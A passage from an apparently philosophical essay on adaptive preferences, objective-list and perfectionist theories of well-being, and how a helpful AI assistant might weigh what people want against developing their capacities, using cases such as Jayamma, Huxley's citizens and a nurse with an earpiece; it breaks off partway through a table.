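In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) replies that people like Jayamma did not have what they wanted. In Baber's sense, a person prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after careful thought and with the relevant information, whether or not she longs for x. A dieter who no longer craves cheese still prefers it to tofu, and would be better off if she could eat it without gaining weight. The fox preferred grapes all along, as he showed by jumping for them once they were within reach. Jayamma would likewise take a better job if somebody offered her one. Until then, she is better off calm than constantly outraged about her bad job. Baber thinks she has sensibly stopped yearning for better work but still prefers it, so her preference remains frustrated.

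This is a good reply to premise 2, and it explains why helping Jayamma get a better job would do more for her than helping her accept the one she has. Baber complains that Nussbaum is speculating about Jayamma's mind, but Baber is speculating too, and Jayamma's behaviour fits both accounts. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have wanted clean water all along, or the programme may have taught them to want it. Surveys on wife-beating leave the same doubt. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was acceptable fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules rather than their own preferences, and that education showed them the difference. We can't tell from the figures alone whether this happened or the women's values changed.

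Baber accepts that hardship sometimes changes what people prefer, but thinks such cases are rare. In the 1973 bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name, one hostage did not jump at the chance to escape, and begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. In such cases, the desire theorist can't reply that the person still wants something better and would take it if she could. The theorist has to say that people who have come to prefer captivity are well off in it, or find some way to discount the preference.

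Serene Khader has tried to identify the harmful cases without treating the people in them as dupes. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on her 2011 book, gives her definition. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require such a preference to be irrational or unconscious.

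Khader also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may think that a woman prefers her situation when she is only making the best of it, a point Baber also makes. They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on her. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may be protecting her income and physical safety. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader wants outsiders to avoid these mistakes by starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and working out the rest with the people they mean to help.

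Khader's definition is useful to an aid worker, but it can't refute desire theory, because flourishing is part of the definition. Her third condition even helps the desire theorist. If a person would change a preference after examining it and living in better conditions, the theorist can say that the person's informed preference was for something else. The difficult cases are people who would not change their preferences. Khader admits that some people really do not prefer flourishing, and that they are hard cases for her own theory. The reviewer also asks why we should call a preference adaptive when the only thing wrong is the options the person had.

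### How much can information correct?

Baber's reply, like informed-desire theories, depends on what people would choose if they were informed. Sometimes information is clearly enough to change the choice. A woman called Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. On Baber's reading, she believed that she would be homeless if she left. In fact, her own family took her in. She had always preferred a home without beatings, and was mistaken only about whether she could have one.

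Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, thought as carefully as she could, and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice. Nussbaum asks what this state of mind is. A woman who fears a violent husband is presumably not in it, and perhaps neither is one who has always believed she is worth very little. But if rational choice requires self-respect, Harsanyi's definition depends on an ideal of how people should regard themselves, not only on what they want.

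Nussbaum gives the example of a group of self-employed women in Ahmedabad who make videos of poor women at work, for instance as health workers. Women who watch the videos say they gain the confidence to learn something new. We would naturally say that the videos removed an obstacle to what these women really wanted. We would not say that about a video that taught them to stay indoors all day, though it too would have changed what they chose. The cases differ partly because the real videos are accurate, since women like these can become health workers, and a desire theorist may appeal to that. But a completely accurate film about the dangers of going out might also keep them at home. Whoever decides which accurate films to show, and how often, needs a view about what it would be good for the women to want.

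Brandt tried to keep values out of the process. His cognitive psychotherapy confronts people with facts, without authority, reward, punishment or evaluative language. He thought it would remove attitudes that people had picked up from their culture without any experience to support them, such as contempt for refuse collectors or a horror of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that a child without such cultural teaching might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a concern for the poor, which Brandt did not want to remove. Brandt also discusses a rich man who grew up poor during the Depression and still eats stale bread and wears second-hand clothes to save money. He calls the man's desire to save exaggerated. But a desire is exaggerated only if it is stronger than it ought to be, and a therapist who relies on facts alone cannot know how strong it ought to be.

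Some of the desires that make lives thin depend on factual mistakes, and full information does remove those. Idealisers who claim it does more are usually relying on a view about what is worth wanting. That view may be right, but they need to argue for it, just as an objective-list theorist does.

### Contentment by design

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows its citizens in bottles and shapes their wants to suit the work it assigns them. Technicians deprive lowest-caste embryos of oxygen so that the adults will be content with simple jobs. Nurses use electric shocks to teach infants of another caste to hate books and flowers. Recorded voices continue the lessons during sleep, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, explains that people get what they want and never want what they can't get.

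Jayamma would take a better job, but most of Huxley's citizens would refuse a better life, because their rulers have changed what they are disposed to want. According to Nussbaum, Mill thought men had already done something similar to women, using the whole force of education to make them obey willingly and not just from fear. Nussbaum adds that even if we could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, it would still matter that they were undernourished or unable to lead a normal life. If she is right, getting what they want doesn't guarantee that people's lives go well, since their wants can be changed to match what they get.

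A desire theorist who excludes every desire that other people planted will exclude some that are good to satisfy. Heathwood asks whether a silly gadget benefits a person who wants it only because subliminal advertising brainwashed him, and the natural answer is no. But a child who grows up in a musical family may love music because her parents made sure of it before she was old enough to agree, and playing the piano is surely good for her. To exclude only desires produced in bad ways, the theorist has to say what makes a way bad without mentioning the quality of the life it leads to.

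Appealing to informed preferences helps with some of Huxley's citizens. A man who hates books because he was given electric shocks in infancy might lose his aversion if he understood where it came from and saw that books were harmless. Brandt's therapy is best suited to this kind of case. But the oxygen-starved lift operator may be unable to understand what he has missed, however patiently anyone explains it. We can imagine a version of him who does understand, but that version has a mind he never had, and it is not obvious why its preferences should determine what is good for him.

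A desire theorist who adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts frustrated ones, weighting each by its strength, has a reply that doesn't depend on where the desires came from. Suppose a citizen in the novel has 50 desires of strength 1 and all of them are fulfilled, for a total of 50. Without the rulers' conditioning, he would have had 100 desires of strength 2. If 70 of these had been fulfilled, his total would have been 140 − 60 = 80, so the rulers have made his life worse. If only 60 had been fulfilled, his total would have been 120 − 80 = 40, so they have made it better. (The break-even point is 62.5 fulfilled desires.) The theory therefore doesn't automatically favour people who want little, but its verdict depends entirely on how often the stronger desires would have been frustrated. It also ignores what the desires are for, so he would score just as high if the rulers had given him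 100 equally strong desires for snacks and fulfilled the same number.

The remaining option is to accept that the citizens are well off and condemn the rulers for deceiving and controlling them. One can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, for example by reading their diary and putting it back. But this view seems incomplete, because most readers of the novel pity the people Mond governs as well as disapproving of him. It is hard to see why anyone should pity people for a wrong that hasn't left them worse off.

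### Wants that never formed

The orphan monk does not want to be a gardener because he cannot picture a gardener's life. He need not be poor, his desires are far from trivial, and nobody need have kept him ignorant on purpose. If gardening would suit him much better, then someone can get everything he wants and still be badly off because he never wanted something that would have been better for him.

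Baber's account of preference also covers this kind of case. Her example is a student who takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit, though she would choose Sanskrit if she knew about it. Baber says that the student already prefers Sanskrit and is mistaken about her own preferences. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, the student may already have the curiosity and the taste for grammar that would lead her to choose Sanskrit as soon as somebody described it. If so, a desire theorist can say that her life lacks something she prefers, and premise 2 is false of her.

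But few of the things at issue are like this. Hearing about cardiology, the violin or a thirty-year marriage teaches people very little about what it would be like to have them. People usually come to value such things by spending years on them, and they change in the process. As with Griffin's caviar, a person may get nothing out of the thing until her taste has changed. At nineteen, the nursing student might hear all about cardiology and honestly say that it sounds dull. She has no hidden preference for it, only the capacity to acquire one, and she could acquire many others too, including a taste for gambling. If we say that her life is poorer without cardiology but not without gambling, we need a reason for picking out the first capacity. A desire theorist could say that cardiology would lead to more fulfilled desires overall. That may be true in an ordinary life, but a sufficiently capable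 assistant could also fulfil a gambler's desires by supplying money and winnings.

Desire theorists have more to say about the other cases than about wants that never formed. The grass-counter will trouble people who already think some things are more worth wanting than others, but a desire theorist can accept the theory's verdict without much embarrassment, since such grass-counters hardly exist. Baber's reply deals with most of the cases about deprivation, but not with people whose preferences have really changed or with Huxley's oxygen-starved workers. The theory can still give a verdict about them that many readers find incredible. But those cases require a captor or a tyrant, while wants can fail to form in anyone, because nobody has tried most things.

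A want that never formed is the most serious of the four cases for an AI that learns from what people already want, because it leads to no request, click or complaint. The other three tend to leave some evidence. Jayamma will take a better job if the assistant finds her one, and people who want to leave an oppressive arrangement often tell someone they trust. But a student who has never heard of Sanskrit won't ask to learn it, and neither will one who knows about it and dislikes it. Reward models don't help by themselves, since they learn from comparisons between options that somebody thought to show.

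An assistant can try to find out what someone would want by offering unfamiliar things. Desire theorists should favor this, because it may uncover preferences like the one for Sanskrit. But nobody has time to try everything, so the assistant has to guess what is worth trying, and a short trial is misleading for many of the things that objective-list theorists care about. Suppose the assistant suggests that the nurse manage one difficult patient without the earpiece, with a doctor standing by. She finds it slow and frightening, as most people would the first time, and asks for the earpiece back. If the assistant learns only from her choices, it will become more confident that she does not want to understand her work.

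## What do objective-list and perfectionist accounts put in place of preferences?

An assistant that follows preferences will give the nurse her earpiece back after one frightening shift. Objective-list theorists and perfectionists think the assistant should also consider whether her life contains the things that are good for people, so they have to say what those things are.

### Lists of goods

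John Finnis, a philosopher of law, named seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). One is practical reasonableness, or using one's intelligence to choose how to live. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum listed ten capabilities, things that people should be able to do and be. The table sets both lists beside Fletcher's six goods.

| | Finnis | Nussbaum | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
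| Other people | Friendship | Affiliation | Friendship |
| Understanding | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought | |
| Directing one's life | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason; control over one's environment | |
| Accomplishment | | | Achievement |
| Feeling | | Emotions | Happiness; pleasure |
| The body | Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | |
| Other items | Play; aesthetic experience; religion | Play; living with other species | Self-respect; virtue |

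*The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, friendship, autonomy, knowledge of important matters and significant achievement. The words "important" and "significant" presumably exclude trivial knowledge and achievements, such as counting blades of grass.

All these lists include friendship in some form, but they differ on whether to include understanding. Fletcher leaves out knowledge. If he is right, the nurse's ignorance of her own work is not bad for her in itself, although she still lacks achievement and perhaps some self-respect. An assistant that used his list would have a reason to let her do difficult things, but no reason to explain them to her unless the explanation helped her do them or gave her pleasure.

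Nussbaum wrote her list for people who design constitutions, and it is not a complete theory of well-being. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each capability, and to leave adults free not to use it. Someone who fasts, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well nourished. But a person can lack a capability even when nobody is stopping her. Nussbaum distinguishes innate equipment from internal capabilities, which people develop through training and practice, and adds that people also need circumstances in which they can use them. At forty, the nurse has the circumstances but has never developed the internal capability to treat a patient unaided, so she cannot decide to work without the earpiece tomorrow in the way that someone who fasts can decide to eat.

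Critics complain that a list doesn't explain why its items belong there, such as why it includes knowledge but not fame. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, compares a list theorist to someone who says a liquid boils at 100°C because it is water, but has no idea why water boils at that temperature. Fletcher has answered that hedonists can't say why pleasure is good for us either, and desire theorists can't say why getting what we want is. This is a fair reply, since all explanation stops somewhere, but a list theorist with six goods has six unexplained facts where a hedonist has one. She can also do little more than ask whether a new candidate, such as skill at a new computer game, seems good.

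### Perfectionism in three versions

Perfectionists offer an explanation of why certain things are good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) notes that some philosophers call any theory with a list of objective goods perfectionist, but in the older and narrower sense a perfectionist derives the goods from human nature. Von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success*, following the philosopher Dale Dorsey, divides such a theory into three parts: a principle that developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good for a human being, an account of which capacities are central, and an account of what counts as developing and exercising them. A perfectionist who wants to explain our good has to give both accounts without making value judgements. If she picks out the central capacities by asking which ones are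 good to exercise, she can't then say that exercising them is good because they are central.

The fullest modern version is Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), although Hurka avoids the term "well-being" and prefers to speak of what is good. He finds the properties essential to human beings in our bodies and in our ability to form beliefs and intentions rationally, and from these he derives three kinds of perfection. Physical perfection is the good functioning of the body, from healthy circulation to athletic skill. Theoretical perfection is having many true, justified beliefs that are related in complex ways. Practical perfection is carrying out many aims that fit together, as when one plan for running a hospital ward organises dozens of smaller tasks.

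Hurka can use his requirement of complexity to explain what is missing from the knowledge of the mathematician who counts blades of grass. If the nurse understood how a failing heart pumps, she could explain why her patient's ankles swell, why he sleeps propped up on pillows, and why a drug that makes him urinate more helps him breathe. The mathematician may have just as many true beliefs about lawns, but none of them explains any of the others.

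In *What is Good and Why* (2007), Richard Kraut argues that we cannot tell what is good for a living thing until we know what kind of thing it is. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, illustrate the point with coffee, which is good for a tired spouse but poisonous to a dog. On Kraut's developmental account, human beings flourish by developing their powers and enjoying their use, including sensory, emotional and social powers as well as reason. This helps explain what is wrong with the assistant wording the nurse's messages to her friends. They may like the messages better than anything she would have written, but writing them herself would have exercised her social powers.

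Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) concentrates on one good, which she defines as a difficult process that competently brings about some result. A process is difficult if it takes intense effort. She argues that achievements are valuable because they exercise two central capacities, practical rationality when people plan well for their goals and the will when they persevere. So difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. A climber and a helicopter passenger may enjoy the same view from a summit, but only the climber has achieved anything. On this account, the assistant takes away some of the value of the nurse's work just by making it easy.

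Bradford's account might seem to imply that a procedure is worth less when done by a nurse with twenty years' experience, who finds it routine, than by a beginner who is terrified of it. That would be odd, but a defender can reply that the nurse's effort includes the years of practice. It is harder to deny that the grass-counter's work has some value on this account, since counting every blade in a park must take enormous perseverance.

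### Why supplying is not enough

An objective list gives an assistant a reason to strengthen people only if the list includes goods, such as achievement, that people must attain through their own efforts. An assistant can supply pleasure directly, and it can supply knowledge too if being told the right answer counts as knowing it. For a perfectionist, the good lies in developing and exercising a capacity, which nobody can do for someone else. If an assistant takes over the nurse's reasoning, she may get a better result, but she loses the good she would have gained from reasoning herself.

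Perfectionism also supplies the reason we lacked earlier for treating a taste for cardiology differently from a taste for gambling. Playing a slot machine exercises almost none of a person's reason or will, while practicing cardiology exercises a great deal of both. Poker exercises a fair amount too, so a perfectionist should admit that a good poker player gets something out of the game besides money.

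People have to develop their own capacities, which limits what anyone else can do for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kant thought we could not have a duty to promote other people's perfection, but it holds that we can still promote it indirectly, by giving people conditions in which they can develop themselves. An assistant might explain a decision before carrying it out, find the nurse a patient teacher, or leave her the part of a task she can nearly do.

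A perfectionist assistant need not stop supplying things. If it plans the nurse's meals and she spends the hour she saves on the violin, she may develop more than she would have by cooking. The earpiece makes her life poorer only if nothing replaces the thinking it saves her. Perfectionists can also accept that people with different talents do best by developing in different ways, so they need not insist on cardiology.

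A perfectionist must also say how much development is enough. Those who appeal to human nature tend to want as much as possible, since a person with extraordinary potential who stops at a decent level has not perfected her nature. List theorists can more easily say that a successful life needs only a certain amount of friendship and knowledge. An assistant that followed the maximising version would always find something else for the nurse to work on, even when she was already living very well.

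### Capacities that are not worth having

The wrong-properties objection to perfectionism is that human nature includes much that nobody wants to encourage. If the central capacities are those that only human beings have, they include killing things for fun, as Bernard Williams pointed out. If they are those that all human beings have, they may include the capacity to suffer hypothermia, an example Bradford (2016) discusses in *Problems for Perfectionism*.

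Bradford dismisses the capacity for hypothermia mainly because hypothermia kills people, and so conflicts with the other capacities on the list. This reply doesn't need to appeal to values, since dead people can't exercise any capacities. But it doesn't rule out capacities for spite or deceit, which are compatible with a long and active life.

Dorsey generalizes the objection, doubting that any discovery about human nature would change our minds about what is good for people. If anthropologists showed that holding grudges is as central to human nature as reasoning, hardly anyone would conclude that the nurse should hold more grudges. A perfectionist would probably decide that the anthropologists had misunderstood what "central" means. Bradford thinks that perfectionism survives the objection, though she grants that it would be hard to defend if every account of the central capacities failed.

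Von Kriegstein uses this to attack the most popular argument for perfectionism, that it gives a unified explanation of a plausible list of goods. He argues that perfectionists get a plausible list only by consulting it while they build the theory. When a capacity looks worthless, they adjust their account of human nature to exclude it. An astrologer could likewise revise his rules after every event to fit what had happened, but the fit would not be evidence for astrology. Von Kriegstein does not claim that this refutes perfectionism, since someone with an independent reason to believe that developing human capacities is good may sensibly revise the details. He credits Hurka with defending that principle directly.

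He adds that the theory needs adjustment to account for even knowledge and achievement, which perfectionists usually treat as their best examples. Both require success, and a person can exercise her capacities perfectly and still fail. Careful reasoning from misleading evidence leads to a false belief. If the Wright brothers had shown the same skill and persistence but bad luck had kept their aircraft on the ground, they would have exercised their capacities just as much. The nurse's case is the reverse, because her patients recover although she has hardly exercised her judgement.

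Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should reply that success adds nothing to the value of what a person does, but he regards this as a serious drawback. Most people believe that the Wright brothers' lives went better because they flew. In her later work, Bradford counts the results of exercising a capacity as well as the exercise. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that reasoning has a built-in aim, because anyone who reasons is at least implicitly trying to get things right. A scientist whose excellent work fails because of impure materials has therefore missed something her own reasoning was directed at. Kauppinen's argument is better than an adjustment made just to save the list, since it relies on a claim about reasoning that we can assess on its own. But von Kriegstein is right that a perfectionist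 can't argue for strengthening people merely by pointing to the value of knowledge and achievement, because a list theorist who accepts both goods can say the same.

### Why is it good to fulfil human nature?

Bradford asks why developing the central capacities should be good for anyone, even if a perfectionist has identified them correctly. She calls this the deep problem. If the items on a list all involve human capacities, that is something they have in common, but it doesn't explain what makes them good.

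Bradford considers several answers. A perfectionist might appeal to a more basic kind of value, as Robert Nozick did with organic unity, the unity of diverse parts in a whole. But then organic unity explains our good, and the connection with human nature is a coincidence. An Aristotelian might say that developing human capacities is what flourishing means for a human being. But this tells us only what makes someone a good specimen of humanity. The nurse is also a good or bad specimen of a mammal, a taxpayer and a neighbour, and it is not clear why being a good specimen of one kind should benefit her. Bradford's main answer is that every theory of well-being has its own deep problem.

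Shea and Kintz agree that this puts perfectionists in as good a position as their rivals, but they want a positive explanation and find one in Thomas Aquinas. He held that being and goodness are the same thing, although the two words differ in meaning. Shea and Kintz explain this with a cheetah. A cub cannot yet run at seventy miles an hour, while a sleeping adult has the power but isn't using it. When the adult runs at full speed, the power is fully actual, and the animal is a more complete cheetah than it was asleep. If goodness is the same as being actual or complete, then it is good for living things to fulfil their natures, and this needs no further explanation. On this account, badness is the lack of something a thing ought to have given its nature, so being unable to run is bad for a cheetah but not for a maple tree.

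Hurka calls the identity of goodness and being a "strange doctrine" and thinks it adds nothing to perfectionism. Shea and Kintz claim only that the deep problem has a solution if Aquinas's metaphysics is correct, and they leave defending it to others. Someone unsure whether the nurse is badly off is unlikely to be more certain about Aquinas's metaphysics. Still, they offer a real answer. Without one, perfectionists have to admit that they too leave something unexplained, though one step later than list theorists do.

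### The badness of pain

A toothache seems to be more than the lack of something good. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher argues that any acceptable theory of well-being must allow that pain is bad for us, and that perfectionists cannot explain why it is.

Perfectionists might say that pleasure is good because it exercises our capacity to feel. But a toothache exercises this capacity as much as a massage does, so it should be good too. Kraut suggests that when we are in pain, our sensory system is not functioning as it should. This fits phantom-limb pain, in which disordered nerves make an amputee feel pain in a leg he no longer has, but not the pain of an ordinary broken leg, where the nerves are signalling damage correctly. Fletcher thinks the two pains are equally bad if they feel exactly the same and last equally long. A perfectionist could call both nervous systems disordered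 on the ground that pain reduces well-being, but this would be circular, because the disorder was supposed to explain why pain is bad.

Bradford solves this by looking beyond the senses to practical rationality. Nearly everyone has a standing aim to feel good and not bad. Someone in pain is failing to achieve it, so her practical rationality has produced the wrong result, which Bradford calls "malfilment". Pain from a broken leg and pain in a phantom limb are then bad for the same reason.

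Fletcher replies that pain is bad for newborn babies, who have no such aim because they cannot think about feeling good. Even if babies want the pain to stop, failing to get what one wants is not a failure of the capacity to want. Fletcher wants Tottenham Hotspur to win the league every season, and his capacity to want is not defective when they don't. He also doesn't think separate theories for babies and adults would help, because if the way pain feels is enough to make it bad for a baby, it would be strange for the feeling to stop mattering as the baby grows up.

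Kauppinen tries to answer this objection by arguing that unpleasant experience has a built-in aim, which it reaches only when all such experience has ended. The argument is meant to work whether an unpleasant experience is like a command to get rid of it, as some philosophers of mind think, or represents something in the body as bad, as others do. While a pain continues, the aim is frustrated, whether or not the person in pain has any goals. Kauppinen adds that the capacity to feel good and bad helps to make each of us who we are, so its failures are bad for us. This account covers babies, and it also explains why stronger pains are worse, since they are further from reaching the aim.

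Kauppinen's solution seems to me better than Bradford's, but its explanation is still odd. He says that a pain is bad because of how it feels, in the sense that the feeling sets the aim that is frustrated. Most people would say that the feeling is bad even without a frustrated aim. Hurka later counts pleasure as a separate good that needs no perfectionist explanation. As Bradford objects, this gives up the unity that was supposed to make perfectionism better than a list. But it has a sensible practical result, because an assistant would have to weigh the misery of the nurse's unaided shifts against what she learned from them.

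### More excellent and worse off

Even a perfectionist who could explain pain would have to deal with people who make sacrifices to achieve excellence. Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, describes Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62 who is about to retire to Tuscany, where she can enjoy walks, books, good food and time with her friends and grandchildren. Then the government asks her to help prevent a war. She accepts, serves well for six years, and has five pleasant years of retirement before dying of a stroke that would have killed her at the same age anyway. Haybron thinks that the work was more admirable than retirement and used more of her abilities, but that she would have been better off in Tuscany. She could agree without regretting her choice, and she would have good reason to feel insulted if her colleagues treated the sacrifice as nothing.

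Kauppinen (2009), in *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, replies that a perfectionist should look at Angela's whole life. She has used her diplomatic skills for decades and neglected other capacities, so retirement would give her a more balanced life. He illustrates this with three capacities, A, B and C, each scored from 0 to 100 for how far a person develops and exercises it over her lifetime. He gives them different weights and subtracts a penalty for imbalance:

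perfection = 1.5A + B + 0.8C − (the total distance of A, B and C from their average)

If Angela carries on working, she scores 80, 50 and 20. The weighted sum is 120 + 50 + 16 = 186 and the penalty is 30 + 0 + 30 = 60, which leaves 126. If she retires early, she scores 60, 50 and 37. The weighted sum is lower, at 169.6, but the penalty is only 11 + 1 + 12 = 24, which leaves 145.6, so early retirement scores higher. (Kauppinen gives 144.6 because of a slip in adding up the penalty.)

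The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If retirement had raised C to 25 instead of 37, it would have scored 120 and lost. Kauppinen thinks this is the right result, because a diplomat who had spent her life taking it easy would be better off accepting the job. But we can also imagine that Angela has already had a balanced life, with long holidays and plenty of time for her family, and at 62 is simply tired. She still seems better off in Tuscany, and balance can't explain why. Bradford raises a different worry: if every capacity should be exercised at some point, then presumably the capacities for pain and sadness should be too.

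Haybron thinks perfectionists confuse two ideas of perfection, being admirable and making full use of one's abilities. His example is Frank, a successful artist who adopts a severely disabled boy after the boy's parents die. Caring for him leaves Frank little time for friends, sailing or jazz, and forces him into duller commercial work. His life becomes more admirable but uses fewer of his abilities. If perfection means being admirable, the theory implies that Frank is better off, which is hard to believe. If it means using one's abilities, the theory plausibly implies that he is worse off, but it loses its traditional link with virtue.

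Perfectionists who want an AI to strengthen people can accept the second option, since they care mainly about abilities. They still have to address Angela and Andreas, a guitar maker described by Haybron (2023). Andreas pursued perfection in his instruments at the expense of his own well-being, though he could have built very good guitars for a larger firm. He is glad he made that choice, but believes he would have been better off if he hadn't. A person can reasonably want to be excellent for reasons other than her own good, so an assistant that helps her should not assume that it is also making her better off.

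### Combining worth and wanting

Hybrid theorists hold that what is good for a person must both have worth and be something the person wants or enjoys. Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), held that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent. Shelly Kagan explored a similar proposal in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009). Darwall argued in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) that the best life consists of activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth. Parfit had already suggested that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have described half of what is good for us.

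Suppose we multiply the worth of an activity by how much the person enjoys it. Quiz shows have a worth of 1 and the nurse enjoys them at 8, so they contribute 8. Cardiology has a worth of 10, but she doesn't enjoy it at all, so lessons contribute nothing. If she came to enjoy cardiology even at 2, it would contribute 20. Multiplying also removes the sudden drop that troubled Sen and Williams, because a thing's value shrinks gradually as the person's enjoyment fades.

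On this view, as on desire theories, an assistant that forces lessons on the nurse does her no good in itself. But the assistant also has a strong reason to help her acquire the taste, which a desire theorist would recommend only if it led to more satisfied desires. The hybrid view therefore settles much of the argument about how an assistant should treat an unwilling student, but leaves open whether she is missing anything if she stays unwilling and content. Hybrid theorists also have to say which things have worth, so they need a list or a theory of human nature, as objectivists do. And they have trouble explaining simple pleasures such as a hot bath, which seems good for a tired nurse even though it is not an encounter with excellence.

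Prinzing suggests that perfectionism and desire theory may not be rivals at all. Desire theorists, hedonists and list theorists say which features make something good for a person. Perfectionism, as he understands it, explains why those features matter. A desire theorist could say that people are by nature creatures with desires, and that such creatures do well when they get what they want. A hedonist could say that people are fundamentally subjects of experience, who do well when their experiences are good. Prinzing thinks that many people already reason in this way. Some who want a deaf child to have treatment that would let her hear argue that she will otherwise miss part of a full human life, even if she would grow up happy in a deaf community and want to stay there. (Many deaf parents disagree, so the example shows that the thought is common, not that it is correct.)

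Perfectionism is harder to combine with desire theory than Prinzing suggests. He says that success for a desirer consists in getting what they want. But Fletcher's point about Tottenham Hotspur was that someone whose desires are frustrated has not failed at desiring. If Fletcher is right, our nature as desirers doesn't explain why getting what we want is good for us.

Prinzing himself thinks people are several kinds of thing at once, including organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, so he favours an objective list. His proposal turns the dispute about well-being into one about what people fundamentally are, on which he hopes philosophers will make better progress. It also means that perfectionism alone no longer implies that an assistant should strengthen anyone. A perfectionist who thinks the nurse is fundamentally a creature with desires will find nothing wrong with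 the earpiece, as long as the nurse still wants it.

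## Which preferences count when helping people changes what they want?

Whether the nurse still wants the earpiece depends partly on what her assistant does. If it spends two years training her to work without one, she will probably come to care about things that leave her cold now, such as spotting a failing heart early or getting a frightened patient to talk. A desire theorist who asks whether the training did her good then has two sets of desires to measure it by, and the training itself produced one of them. (Adaptive preferences raise the same difficulty in reverse, since hardship tends to shrink what people want and education tends to enlarge it.)

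### Two lives and a drug

Suppose that in life A the nurse keeps the earpiece. Her desires have a total strength of 20, and she gets 95 per cent of what she wants, so 19 is fulfilled and 1 is frustrated. In life B she goes through the training and wants much more afterwards. Her desires have a total strength of 60, but they are harder to fulfil and she gets only 70 per cent of what she wants, so 42 is fulfilled and 18 is frustrated.

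The simple desire theory subtracts frustration from fulfilment, so life A scores 18 and life B scores 24. On this theory, the training was good for her, although it left her far more frustrated. Life A would have scored higher if she had got less than 65 per cent of what she wanted in life B.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defends antifrustrationism, which counts only frustrated preferences. On this view, having a satisfied preference is no better than not having it. We should satisfy the preferences people have, but we do no good by creating and satisfying extra ones. Fehige was concerned with how good whole worlds are, but applied within a single life, his view favours A, which contains 1 unit of frustration, while training contains 18. Training could be better than A only if the nurse got more than 59 of the 60 units she wanted afterwards.

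The view that only frustrated desires matter is partly right, since making someone thirsty and then giving them water does them no favour. But a person in a dreamless coma has no frustrated desires, and few people would envy her. It would also be strange to keep a child away from music because he will sometimes play worse than he would like.

The nurse's answer depends on whether we ask her before or after the training. Before it, she prefers A, which is comfortable and gives her nearly everything she cares about. After it, she prefers B and is a little embarrassed by the person she used to be. She is sincere both times, and may be well informed both times.

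Desire theorists who judge a life by the sum of its fulfilled desires have a further problem. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because you have ample supplies. The desire, the injection and the after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and your life otherwise goes on as it does now. The drug frustrates only your desire not to be an addict, which later becomes a desire to be cured. That desire is fairly weak, because the addiction causes you little inconvenience beyond having to remember to carry your supplies.

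Suppose the nurse takes this drug in life A. Her morning desires have a total strength of 40 and are all fulfilled. Her wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 2.

| Life | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Fulfilled minus frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps the earpiece | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| B: trains | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| A with the drug | 59 | 3 | 56 |

Summing ranks the drugged life far above both others. Antifrustrationism ranks it below A, which seems right, but well above B, so it implies that the nurse would be better off drugged than educated.

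Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, which excludes the morning cravings from the sum. But an assistant could satisfy this restriction by replacing the drug with a game the person really likes and letting her win whenever she wants. The sum would be as high as before, and Heathwood would have no reason to exclude any of it.

### Asking about whole lives

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This handles the addict's case but fails for pain. Someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the rule implies, absurdly, that the agony isn't bad for him. Parfit therefore counts only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict prefers not to become addicted and later wishes she could stop. She took her desire for the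 drug each morning into account when she formed these preferences, so Parfit doesn't count it again.

This works because the addict's preferences before and after the injection agree, but the nurse's preferences about the training do not. Parfit discusses a small case of this kind, in which he could spend the evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear* and would never regret either choice. He thinks we should compare the strength of the preferences he would have had in each case, including the one he didn't choose. If he would have been mildly glad to have gone to the party but is very glad to have read the play, reading gave him a better evening. By the same reasoning, if the nurse would be mildly content with life A and delighted with life B, then B is better for her.

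In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) considers a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist thinks full information will sometimes remove the conflict between these preferences, since a man may want to marry only on condition that he will go on wanting to be married. But ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty. Going by the preferences the philosopher actually ends up with doesn't help him decide either, because then Oxford is best if he goes to Oxford and Sweden is best if he goes to Sweden.

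Bykvist also argues that a life can be worse for someone even though she would prefer it whatever happened. In the table below, a positive number means the nurse is in favour of a life as a whole, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is indifferent. The numbers are Bykvist's, though he does not apply them to nurses.

| | Attitude to the life without training | Attitude to the life with training |
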